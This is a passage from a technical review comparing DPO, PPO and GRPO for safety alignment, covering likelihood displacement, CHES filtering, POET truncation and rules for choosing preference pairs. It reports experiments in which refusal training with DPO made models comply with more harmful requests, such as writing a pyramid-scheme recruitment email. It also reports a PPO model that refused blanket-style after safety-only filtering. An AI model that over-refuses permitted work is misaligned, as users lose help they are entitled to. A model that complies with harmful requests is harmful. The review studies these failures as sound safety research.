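| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The helpfulness column gives a reward model's score relative to Beaver, a model released with SafeRLHF. A positive number means more helpful than Beaver.

The team also ran iterative DPO, starting from the model with the extra SFT. A learned reward model labelled the answers, and each round's model became the reference for the next. One round brought the safety rate to 86.7%, and two rounds brought it level with PPO's. This suggests that much of DPO's problem came from training on answers that the model would not have written itself. Helpfulness barely changed and stayed almost 5 points below that of PPO from the Alpaca model, as would happen if the model refused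 too readily.

In the table's fairest comparisons, both methods start from the same SFT model and use all the pairs. PPO leads DPO by 44 points when both start from the Alpaca model and by 28 points when both start from the model with extra SFT.

Some details of the experiment may have favoured PPO. The models used to score safety and helpfulness came from the SafeRLHF project, so they may make the same mistakes as a reward model trained on SafeRLHF labels. Xu and colleagues also trained PPO with refinements such as large batches and a reference model gradually updated towards the model being trained. But on HH-RLHF, a separate dialogue dataset, such refinements raised PPO's average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, while DPO's average was 0.611. Human raters on the same dataset preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%. Shared mistakes and refinements of this size seem unlikely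 to explain a 28-point gap in safety.

### The same filters made PPO less safe

Xu and colleagues also tried the filters on PPO. They describe removing pairs with two safe answers as a further step after removing pairs with two unsafe ones, so the last row below uses only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

| Pairs in the data | DPO safety rate | PPO safety rate | DPO helpfulness | PPO helpfulness |
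|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8% | 99.5% | −1.62 | 1.69 |
| No pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 92.6% | 2.46 | 5.88 |
| Only one safe and one unsafe answer | 95.8% | 94.9% | −2.86 | −8.04 |

PPO's safety rate fell by 7 points after the first filter and recovered by only 2 after the second. Its average harm score, on which lower is safer, got worse both times, rising from −12.1 to −9.1 and then to −4.5. After both filters, the PPO model often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model had by then learned only about safety, and refusing is always safe.

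PPO needs pairs in which both answers are unsafe, probably because they train the reward model to distinguish degrees of harm. PPO samples many partly harmful answers during training, and a reward model that can grade them steers the language model towards safer ones. DPO doesn't sample answers during training, so it gains less from learning these distinctions, and it still raises a harmful answer's probability relative to that of a worse one.

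On the fully filtered data, DPO was slightly ahead of PPO on safety and well ahead on helpfulness. But only DPO had the extra SFT on safe answers, and the one-point safety gap may be noise. Even so, the choice of pairs was enough to erase PPO's large lead.

The paper's headline table compares DPO with the extra SFT and both filters, at 95.8%, to PPO without the extra SFT or the filters, at 99.5%. The 4-point gap therefore doesn't show the effect of the algorithm alone. With the same data and the same starting model, the gap was either 28 or 44 points. The table's SFT row gives 52.1% rather than the Alpaca model's 41.6%, probably because it describes the model after the extra SFT. For the first-generation Llama, the table gives safety rates of 93.1% for DPO, 98.6% for PPO and 100% for iterative DPO.

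### When people vote for toxic answers

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO on safety by an average of 2.3 points over five datasets. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI had trained with SFT. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs, then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to run PPO on the same prompts. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each.

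The safety score averages two tests, ToxiGen and XSTest. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic answers. XSTest includes both safe and unsafe prompts, and GPT-4 identifies which ones the model refuses. A model scores well on XSTest by refusing the unsafe prompts and answering the safe ones, so needless refusals also lower its safety score.

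| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |
| Average of all five | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 |
| Average without Chatbot Arena | 92.7 | 92.5 | −0.2 |

PPO's lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. DPO is ahead on three of the other four datasets, but all four gaps are below one point, which is well within the noise. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and that test alone gives each model's combined score a standard error of roughly 0.8 points.

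Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Training on these votes lowered the SFT model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. When they used DPO with a larger set of Arena votes from 2024, the score was lower still, at 58.1.

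PPO was therefore safer here because it picked up less of a bad preference. That would be useful to a developer who doesn't trust the labels, but it is little evidence of how well PPO learns from good labels. PPO did learn something from the votes, since its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 49.7, almost as much as DPO's, which rose to 50.8. The KL penalty on sampled answers may have held PPO closer to the SFT model, or the reward model may have learned the toxic preference only weakly. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

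Repeating the comparison on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback data also showed no real difference in safety. The safety score was 92.8 after SFT, 91.7 after DPO, 91.4 after PPO with an 8B reward model and 91.8 after PPO with a 70B reward model.

These ties are weak evidence that the methods learn safety equally well. The SFT models already scored about 92, which left little room for improvement, and some of the data contained little information about safety. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback chose the better answer in only 52.2% of pairs on a safety benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. PPO with this reward model scored 91.8 on safety, the same as SFT. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data chose correctly 63.7% of the time, and PPO with it scored 91.9.

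### A comparison that DPO mostly won

Janiak and colleagues started with a model that had seen no safety data, LLaMA-7B after SFT on the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. They then trained it with each method on a mix of 9,686 general examples and 10,796 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the SafeRLHF project. They acknowledge that leaving safety out of SFT is unusual, but it makes the effect of preference training easy to see.

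They tested the models on 2,465 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF itself, 700 from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged each answer by comparing it with a safe reference answer. The paper gives no standard errors, so the ± values in the table are rough estimates of one standard error, calculated as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a harmful-answer rate $p$ on $n$ requests.

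| Test set | Temperature | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.1 | 17.4% | 1.9% ± 0.3 | 6.1% ± 0.5 | 4.2 ± 0.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.0 | 19.5% | 1.5% ± 0.2 | 5.2% ± 0.4 | 3.7 ± 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 0.1 | 57.9% | 12.6% ± 1.3 | 18.0% ± 1.5 | 5.4 ± 1.9 |
| BeaverTails | 1.0 | 58.1% | 11.0% ± 1.2 | 17.9% ± 1.4 | 6.9 ± 1.9 |
| DataAdvisor | 0.1 | 91.4% | 2.6% ± 0.5 | 0.4% ± 0.2 | −2.2 ± 0.5 |
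| DataAdvisor | 1.0 | 91.3% | 2.4% ± 0.5 | 2.0% ± 0.4 | −0.4 ± 0.7 |

Both methods removed most of the harmful answers. DPO did better than PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF by more than seven standard errors, and on BeaverTails by about three or four. On DataAdvisor, PPO did clearly better at temperature 0.1, with about 4 harmful answers against DPO's 26. At temperature 1.0, the difference was too small to tell which method was better.

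These standard errors reflect only the limited number of test requests. They leave out the judge's mistakes and the random variation between training runs, which could matter because the paper reports one model per method. A second run of PPO might give a result a point or two higher or lower.

The two methods were also tuned differently. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence from the reference model below 6, because needless refusals rose steeply beyond that. For DPO, they set β to 0.1 and describe no such limit. With a looser limit, PPO might have given fewer harmful answers but refused more legitimate requests. With the settings they chose, both methods refused between 0% and about 5% of ordinary instructions, depending on the test set and temperature.

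#### Testing the reward model on its own

PPO depends on its reward model, so Janiak and colleagues tested their reward model separately with best-of-N sampling. Without further training, the SFT model wrote 16 answers to each request, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. At temperature 1.0, this lowered the harmful-answer rate from 19.5% to 8.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 58.1% to 45.3% on BeaverTails and from 91.3% to 73.9% on DataAdvisor.

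The reward model therefore tended to select safer answers, but it could select only from those the SFT model generated. For some DataAdvisor requests, all 16 answers may have been harmful, in which case even a perfect reward model would have had no safe answer to select. The experiment doesn't show how often that happened, so some of the remaining harm may come from the reward model's errors.

With the same reward model, PPO cut the harmful-answer rate on DataAdvisor to 2.0%. PPO can do this because it updates the model repeatedly, so safe answers that were rare at the start become common enough to sample and reinforce. Best-of-N with 16 answers changes the output distribution much less. Its KL divergence is at most $\log 16-15/16\approx1.8$, well below the limit of 6 that the team set for PPO.

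#### Longer answers from DPO

DPO also made the model wordier. On AlpacaFarm prompts at temperature 1.0, the judge rated 43% of the DPO model's answers at least as concise as the reference answer, compared with 62% for PPO and 61% for SFT. On AlpacaEval, another set of general instructions, the figures were 26% for DPO, 56% for PPO and 49% for SFT.

The extra length had some value when the models refused harmful requests. Janiak and colleagues measured whether a refusal also offered a safe alternative or guidance. On DataAdvisor at temperature 1.0, DPO scored 0.75 and PPO 0.33. A user locked out of an email account would probably find the DPO model's refusals more useful. The difference in style also makes the two models' harm rates harder to compare, and the paper doesn't compare those rates for answers of similar length.

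#### Little change in diversity

Neither method caused output diversity to collapse. The table gives the mean embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.0. A higher number means the answers vary more in meaning.

| Prompts | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.258 | 0.246 | 0.264 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.288 | 0.261 | 0.302 |
| Sequential instructions | 0.211 | 0.188 | 0.209 |
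| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.370 | 0.362 | 0.340 |

DPO lowered the distance slightly on all four sets. PPO raised it on two and lowered it on the other two, although the paper's text describes a general reduction. No change was larger than 0.03. Diversity of wording, measured with EAD, rose slightly on every set with DPO and on three of the four with PPO.

Temperature had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 made the DPO model's answers to AlpacaFarm's ordinary prompts more varied, increasing the embedding distance from 0.069 to 0.246. The model's harmful-answer rate did not rise on any of the three test sets.

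### Cleaner pairs may explain DPO's better result

DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4% for Xu and colleagues, but 98.1% for Janiak and colleagues on their own dataset. The starting model doesn't explain the difference, since both teams began from models with SFT on general instructions. The basic DPO settings don't explain it either, since both teams used a β of 0.1 and the same learning rate. Janiak and colleagues trained for five passes over the data instead of two, which may have helped.

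Janiak and colleagues kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF training examples that had one safe and one unsafe answer. Xu and colleagues arrived at the same selection after applying both of their filters, and their non-iterative DPO model matched PPO on safety only in that setting. In both papers, then, DPO did at least about as well as PPO when every safety pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer.

Janiak and colleagues also mixed in general instruction data, so their reward model still had examples in which something other than safety decided which answer was better. This may be why their PPO model avoided the blanket refusals that Xu and colleagues saw after filtering. For a team with a few thousand harmful requests, this suggests pairing each safe answer with a clearly harmful one and keeping separate pairs for helpfulness. But neither paper tested this explanation directly by changing only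 the pairs while starting both methods from the same model.

DPO's results also vary with the base model. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports DPO runs on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer answer always marked as preferred. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the safety rate was 45.2% for Mistral 7B and 78.3% for Llama 3 8B. This 33-point difference between base models is larger than PPO's 28-point lead over DPO after the extra SFT.

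In the same paper, cutting both answers in each pair to the length of the shorter one improved the Mistral result to 82.1%. The paper's proposed explanation is that safe and unsafe answers usually diverge in their first few words, where one refuses and the other complies. Plain DPO scores the whole answer, so much of its training signal can come from later text that matters less for safety. A weak result for plain DPO may therefore reflect that version of the loss more than a general problem with learning from stored pairs.

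### Comparisons on newer models

Tests on more recent models compare DPO with GRPO more often than with PPO. *InvThink* (2025), which trains models to consider what could go wrong before they answer, applied both methods to the same SFT version of Qwen3 8B. GRPO scored better than DPO on every benchmark.

The researchers trained GRPO models with rewards from either WildGuard, a classifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict on harm, or a moderation service that also gives continuous risk scores. WildGuard was the better moderator on its own, but the moderation service produced better GRPO models. Continuous scores can rank answers that all get the same yes-or-no verdict, so GRPO can still learn from those answers. GRPO's advantage over DPO in this experiment may therefore depend on having a graded measure of harm.

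*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) also compares DPO and GRPO, on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It measures harmful-answer rates on StrongREJECT, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, with one answer per request and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Its set-up is closer to work on small reasoning models than any of the Llama 2 experiments are.

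Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, also compared PPO with DPO on a newer base model, Llama 3.1, using the same prompts and a reward model trained on the DPO pairs. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average across all their benchmarks. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They did not tune the reward model, and they reported only an overall average for this comparison, so it doesn't show which method was safer.

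### Safety scores after each training stage

Developers who train open models with DPO and then reinforcement learning publish scores after each stage, which provides another kind of evidence. The table shows Lambert and colleagues' average of six safety benchmarks for Tülu 3, along with Ettinger and colleagues' scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. Scores are best compared within a row because the two projects built their averages separately.

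| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B reasoning model | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

At every size, Tülu 3 was safest before any preference training. DPO lowered the safety score by 5.9 points at 8B, 5.4 at 70B and 2.2 at 405B, and the final stage changed it by less than 2 points in either direction. For Olmo 3, the score rose at both stages. The finished Tülu 3 models at 8B and 70B were still safer on these benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models of the same sizes, which scored 75.2 and 76.5.

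The preference labels are a more likely cause of the drop than a shortage of safety prompts. GPT-4o judged which answers were better, and if it rewarded helpfulness on borderline requests, DPO would have made the model more likely to comply. Safety prompts made up about 15% of the pool the developers drew on for DPO (64,000 of 425,000), compared with about 12% of the Tülu 3 SFT data (111,000 of 939,000). The SFT scores were also very high at 8B and 70B, so they had more room to fall than to rise.

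The last column provides little evidence about RLHF. Tülu 3's final stage used about 30,000 prompts on mathematics and precise instruction following, with automatic checks as the reward. It included no safety prompts, so any change in safety was a side effect of training for other skills. Each stage also changed both the data and the algorithm, so the table can't show how PPO with a reward model would have performed in place of DPO.

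### Which method was safer under which conditions

| Conditions | Safer method | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All SafeRLHF pairs, same SFT model, Llama 2 7B | PPO, by 28 to 44 points | Xu and colleagues |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, Llama 2 7B | About equal (DPO 95.8%, PPO 94.9%), though only DPO had extra SFT | Xu and colleagues |
| Iterative DPO with fresh answers, Llama 2 7B | Equal after two rounds, but PPO was more helpful | Xu and colleagues |
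| Votes that seem to favour toxic answers, Llama 2 13B | PPO, by 12 points, though both methods reduced safety | Ivison and colleagues |
| Four other preference datasets, already safe SFT model, Llama 2 13B | No measurable difference | Ivison and colleagues |
| Safe-versus-unsafe pairs mixed with general data, tested on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, LLaMA-7B | DPO, by 4 to 7 points | Janiak and colleagues |
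| The same models, tested on DataAdvisor | PPO by 2 points at temperature 0.1, no measurable difference at 1.0 | Janiak and colleagues |
| SFT for reasoning about harm, Qwen3 8B | GRPO, on every benchmark | *InvThink* |

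## How DPO can make a model answer more harmful requests

In head-to-head tests, the safety of DPO-trained models varied widely with the choice of preference pairs. One reason is that the DPO loss can fall even as refusals become less likely. In the clearest documented case, researchers used DPO solely to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but the models answered far more of them afterward.

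### A lower loss with fewer refusals

Suppose a model has three possible answers to the request about breaking into an email account: refusal A, a differently worded refusal B, and full instructions. A preference pair marks A as better than B. With β at 0.1, DPO could lead to either of these outcomes:

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Instructions | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.693 |
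| Good outcome | 68.2% | 6.8% | 25% | 0.591 |
| Bad outcome | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.591 |

The loss is the same in both outcomes because the model gives A ten times as often as B in each. But in the bad outcome, the total refusal rate falls from 75% to 22%. The loss doesn't include the probability of the instructions because they aren't in any pair.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the training loss falls. They describe it as benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as another refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

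### The three-answer counterexample

Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, shows how far this can go in theory. If the trained model gives the first, preferred answer a probability of $a$ and the second, dispreferred one a probability of $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

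The loss is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$, so a model that always gives the first answer has the same loss as one that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9.

Every model that RLHF can reach by fitting a reward model to the pairs and then optimizing perfectly against it also minimizes the DPO loss. This theorem follows from DPO's derivation, in which the loss of a language model equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward. The counterexample shows that the reverse is false, since a model can minimize the DPO loss and still give the third answer, which the KL penalty keeps RLHF from ever giving. The theorem also implies that any solution in which PPO exploits a mistake in the reward model minimizes the DPO loss.

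### What changes when no probability is zero

Real language models give every possible answer some probability, so PPO is not strictly prevented from producing any of them. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. DPO can still approach 0.1, 0 and 0.9, because its loss depends only on the first two answers. But PPO can approach the same result if the reward model overrates the third answer. With β at 0.1, the third answer would need to score only about 0.61 points above the first to become nine times as likely.

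The methods therefore differ in degree. PPO's KL penalty still discourages unseen answers, but a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh it.

Two experiments suggest that the problem also occurs when no answer starts with zero probability. In Xu and colleagues' toy experiment, the unseen answer that DPO favoured started with a probability above zero. They also trained Code Llama 34B on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competition problems. With 1,000 attempts and ten submissions per problem, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems and the PPO model 22.4%. The DPO model solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless code. One would expect this result if probability had moved away from both the correct and the incorrect programs.

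The counterexample shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't explain why training would lead to one. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement cannot happen in a simplified model with one-token answers and a fixed internal representation of the prompt. In a real network, training changes that representation, and all the possible answers depend on it.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

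To isolate the cause, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and need only a one-token answer. After SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
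|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

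When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the displacement was mostly harmless, since the probability went to versions of "Yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The explanation lies in how a language model chooses a token. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and compares it with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, called an unembedding. The better the two vectors align, the more likely the token. When DPO trains on a single pair of tokens $y_w$ and $y_l$, the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at a rate that depends on

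$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

where $W$ denotes an unembedding and the angle brackets an inner product. "No" and "Never" share a sense of disagreement, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of it. In Gemma 2B, the difference between them had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. The update therefore did little to favour "No" in particular, and a token such as "Yes" could gain from it.

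The reversal can be temporary. When the researchers trained Gemma 2B without prior SFT, after five steps "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three and "No" had gained 0.94 on average. A developer who stopped training early could have ended up with the worse model.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

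Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens with full refusals. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model generated two answers to every SORRY-Bench prompt, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The team marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They trained the models on 85% of the prompts and held out the rest.

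| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates for held-out prompts dropped similarly. SORRY-Bench counts every answer as either a refusal or fulfilment of the request, so Llama's fulfilment rate rose from about 26% to 67%. The training did not aim to make the models more helpful, so the drop cannot be a side effect of that aim.

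For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. In both original answers, Llama declined in one sentence and then offered other help in identical words. After DPO on such pairs, the model wrote the email.

Training only on pairs where both responses were refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs where neither was. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the drop.

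Pairs of two refusals become more common as a model gets safer. If 90% of a model's sampled answers are refusals, at least 80% of its randomly sampled pairs will consist of two refusals. This is a risk for iterative DPO, which draws new pairs from an increasingly safe model. However, Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO model reached a safety rate of 99.9%, so the problem isn't inevitable. Razin and colleagues tested two small models trained on harmful requests alone, and they don't claim that DPO usually makes models less safe.

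### CHES: a score for similar answers

Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs are likely to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ be the hidden embedding that the model computes from the prompt $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of an answer $y$. Adding these vectors over the whole answer gives $S(y)=\sum_k h_{x,y_{<k}}$, and the score is

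$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle S(y_w),S(y_l)\rangle-\lVert S(y_w)\rVert^2$$

The score measures how strongly the preferred answer's summed vector aligns with the dispreferred answer's, minus how strongly it aligns with itself. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred answer is more likely to lower the probability of the preferred one too.

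Long dispreferred answers tend to raise the score, because the inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive. For selecting safety pairs, the researchers therefore replaced each sum with an average, $m(y)=S(y)/|y|$:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle m(y_w),m(y_l)\rangle-\lVert m(y_w)\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose the preferred refusal has an average vector of (3, 1). A second refusal at (3, 0.5) gives a score of −0.5, while instructions at (1, 2) give −5, so DPO on the two refusals would carry more risk.

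To test the original CHES score, the team ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from general preference datasets, each group with a different level of the score. The higher the score, the more log-probability the preferred answers lost. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden embeddings predicted the losses. Computing CHES takes one pass of the data through the model and no training.

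### Filtering pairs or adding an SFT term

On the safety data, Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. They either kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, or kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The SFT term penalizes any fall in the probability of the preferred answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the email example, the term would favour the good outcome, where refusal A has a probability of 68.2%, over the bad one, where it has 20%. The team also tried "gold" pairs, in which humans had labelled answers from many models.

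| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% with lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred refusals became less likely with filtering and stayed likely with the SFT term. With filtering, their probability presumably moved to other refusals, so the displacement was benign.

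Filtering discards a lot of data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more than that made refusals drop again. A team with 3,000 pairs might keep only 150 to 450, although the right cutoff depends on the model and the data.

Several papers change the loss instead of discarding pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO ignoring answers outside the pairs, and adds a penalty to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs still contain useful information, and uses them as comparison signals instead of training on them directly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right*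 (2026) also keeps the difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, beat DPO plus an SFT term on a general preference dataset with Llama 3 8B. That test measured general answer quality, so it doesn't show whether similar refusals are safe to keep.

### Why the first words matter

Because DPO scores whole answers, it can have little effect on the opening words, which determine whether the model refuses or complies. Suppose the preferred answer is a 12-token refusal and the dispreferred answer is 300 tokens of harmful instructions. DPO can widen the gap between the two answers' scores by making the later steps of the instructions less likely. This may barely change the chance that the model starts to comply, and once it starts, it is likely to continue.

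*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured how early the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers appears. The researchers cut the answers in 1,000 general preference pairs at various points, had models complete them and scored the results. The preferred answers scored higher from early on, and extra tokens added less and less to the gap.

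Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET) therefore cuts both answers to the length of the shorter one. In the example, it would keep the 12-token refusal and the first 12 tokens of the instructions. The labels, the loss and β stay the same, but the whole training signal comes from the part where the model either refuses or complies.

| Starting model | DPO safety rate | DPO with POET |
|---|---|---|
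| Mistral-Base 7B | 45.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 78.3% | 87.3% |

These AdvBench tests didn't measure needless refusals, so some of the gain may have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Making the two answers in each training pair equal in length helps more than just shortening them. On a general instruction benchmark, standard DPO scored 12.9. Cutting each answer to half its own length raised the score to 17.2, while POET, which cuts both answers to the same length, raised it to 24.7.

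POET can fail when the important difference between two answers comes late. Suppose the preferred answer is a short refusal and the dispreferred one opens with the same refusal before giving instructions. Truncation would make the two answers identical, so the model would learn nothing from the pair. If the openings differed by only a word or two, truncation would create the kind of similar pair that can cause displacement. Teams should therefore check that the preferred answer is still better after truncation. In one of the paper's general tests, the ranking stayed the same after truncation for 93.8% of pairs, and POET lowered the score by 2.8 points. In two others, the ranking stayed the same for at least 98.5% of pairs, and POET raised the score by 2.0 and 2.9 points.

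### Pairs from one model or several

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested where the answers in safety pairs should come from. They used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, keeping the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts but varying the source of the answers. They then sent each model 100 AdvBench requests and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4o gave it the maximum harm score of 5. The averages below are over the six models.

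| Source of the pairs | Average harmful-answer rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
| Answers from six small models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the target model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
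| Larger open model's answer preferred to the target model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Dataset's preferred answer over the target model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

The target model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. With only 100 requests per test, some of the individual gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on general capability benchmarks.

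When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, yet the models remained unsafe. A simple classifier could separate the preferred and dispreferred answers almost perfectly, which suggests that the models had learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. The researchers could not identify which cue the models used. For one model trained on the dataset's preferred answers, evening out the answers' lengths lowered the harmful-answer rate only from 51% to 49%, and cleaning up the formatting or matching the answers' relevance raised it slightly.

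Style is probably not the whole explanation. The three worst recipes in the table always marked the target model's own answer as worse, even if it was a good refusal. They may have included many pairs in which both answers were refusals, and some that penalized the safer answer. The fairest test of the source alone is to compare the recipes that used a reward model. Among these, the target model's own answers did 8 points better than the 11-model pool. Razin and colleagues' gold pairs also came from many models and caused no drop in refusals, so mixed sources can work if the labels are reliable.

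*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a related problem with refusals written by people. The developers' model gave these refusals a low probability, and training it towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The developers avoided both side effects by telling the model in its system prompt to refuse, then using the resulting refusal as the preferred answer.

### Rules for selecting safety pairs

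Recent projects use simple rules to choose preference pairs, but few of these rules deal directly with pairs where both answers are refusals. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires the preferred answer to be acceptably safe and the safety gap between the two answers to be large enough. SafeDPO, as described in *BSO* (2026), swaps the labels when an unsafe answer is marked as preferred over a safe one, and leaves pairs unchanged when both answers are safe.

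For the LLM-jp-4 models, the developers sampled four answers per prompt, had a judge score their safety from 1 to 5, and paired the best with the worst. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the best answer had to score above 3 and at least 1 point more than the worst. Two refusals scored 5 and 4 would meet both conditions. The developers also removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That limits length bias, but it would also remove a short refusal paired with full instructions, which is one of the clearest contrasts.

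*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) chooses preference pairs as a group instead of one at a time. For each pair, it subtracts the dispreferred answer's average hidden embedding from the preferred answer's, and treats the difference as the direction in which the pair would push the model. It reduces these directions to a smaller set of features, then aims to select pairs with strong signals that don't duplicate one another. To do this, it builds a matrix with entries $L_{ij}=q_iq_jK_{ij}$, where $q_i$ is the strength of pair $i$ and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of pairs $i$ and $j$, and favours sets of pairs whose matrix has a large determinant. For two pairs of strength 1, the determinant is $1-K_{12}^2$, which is 1 if the pairs have nothing in common and 0 if they are duplicates.

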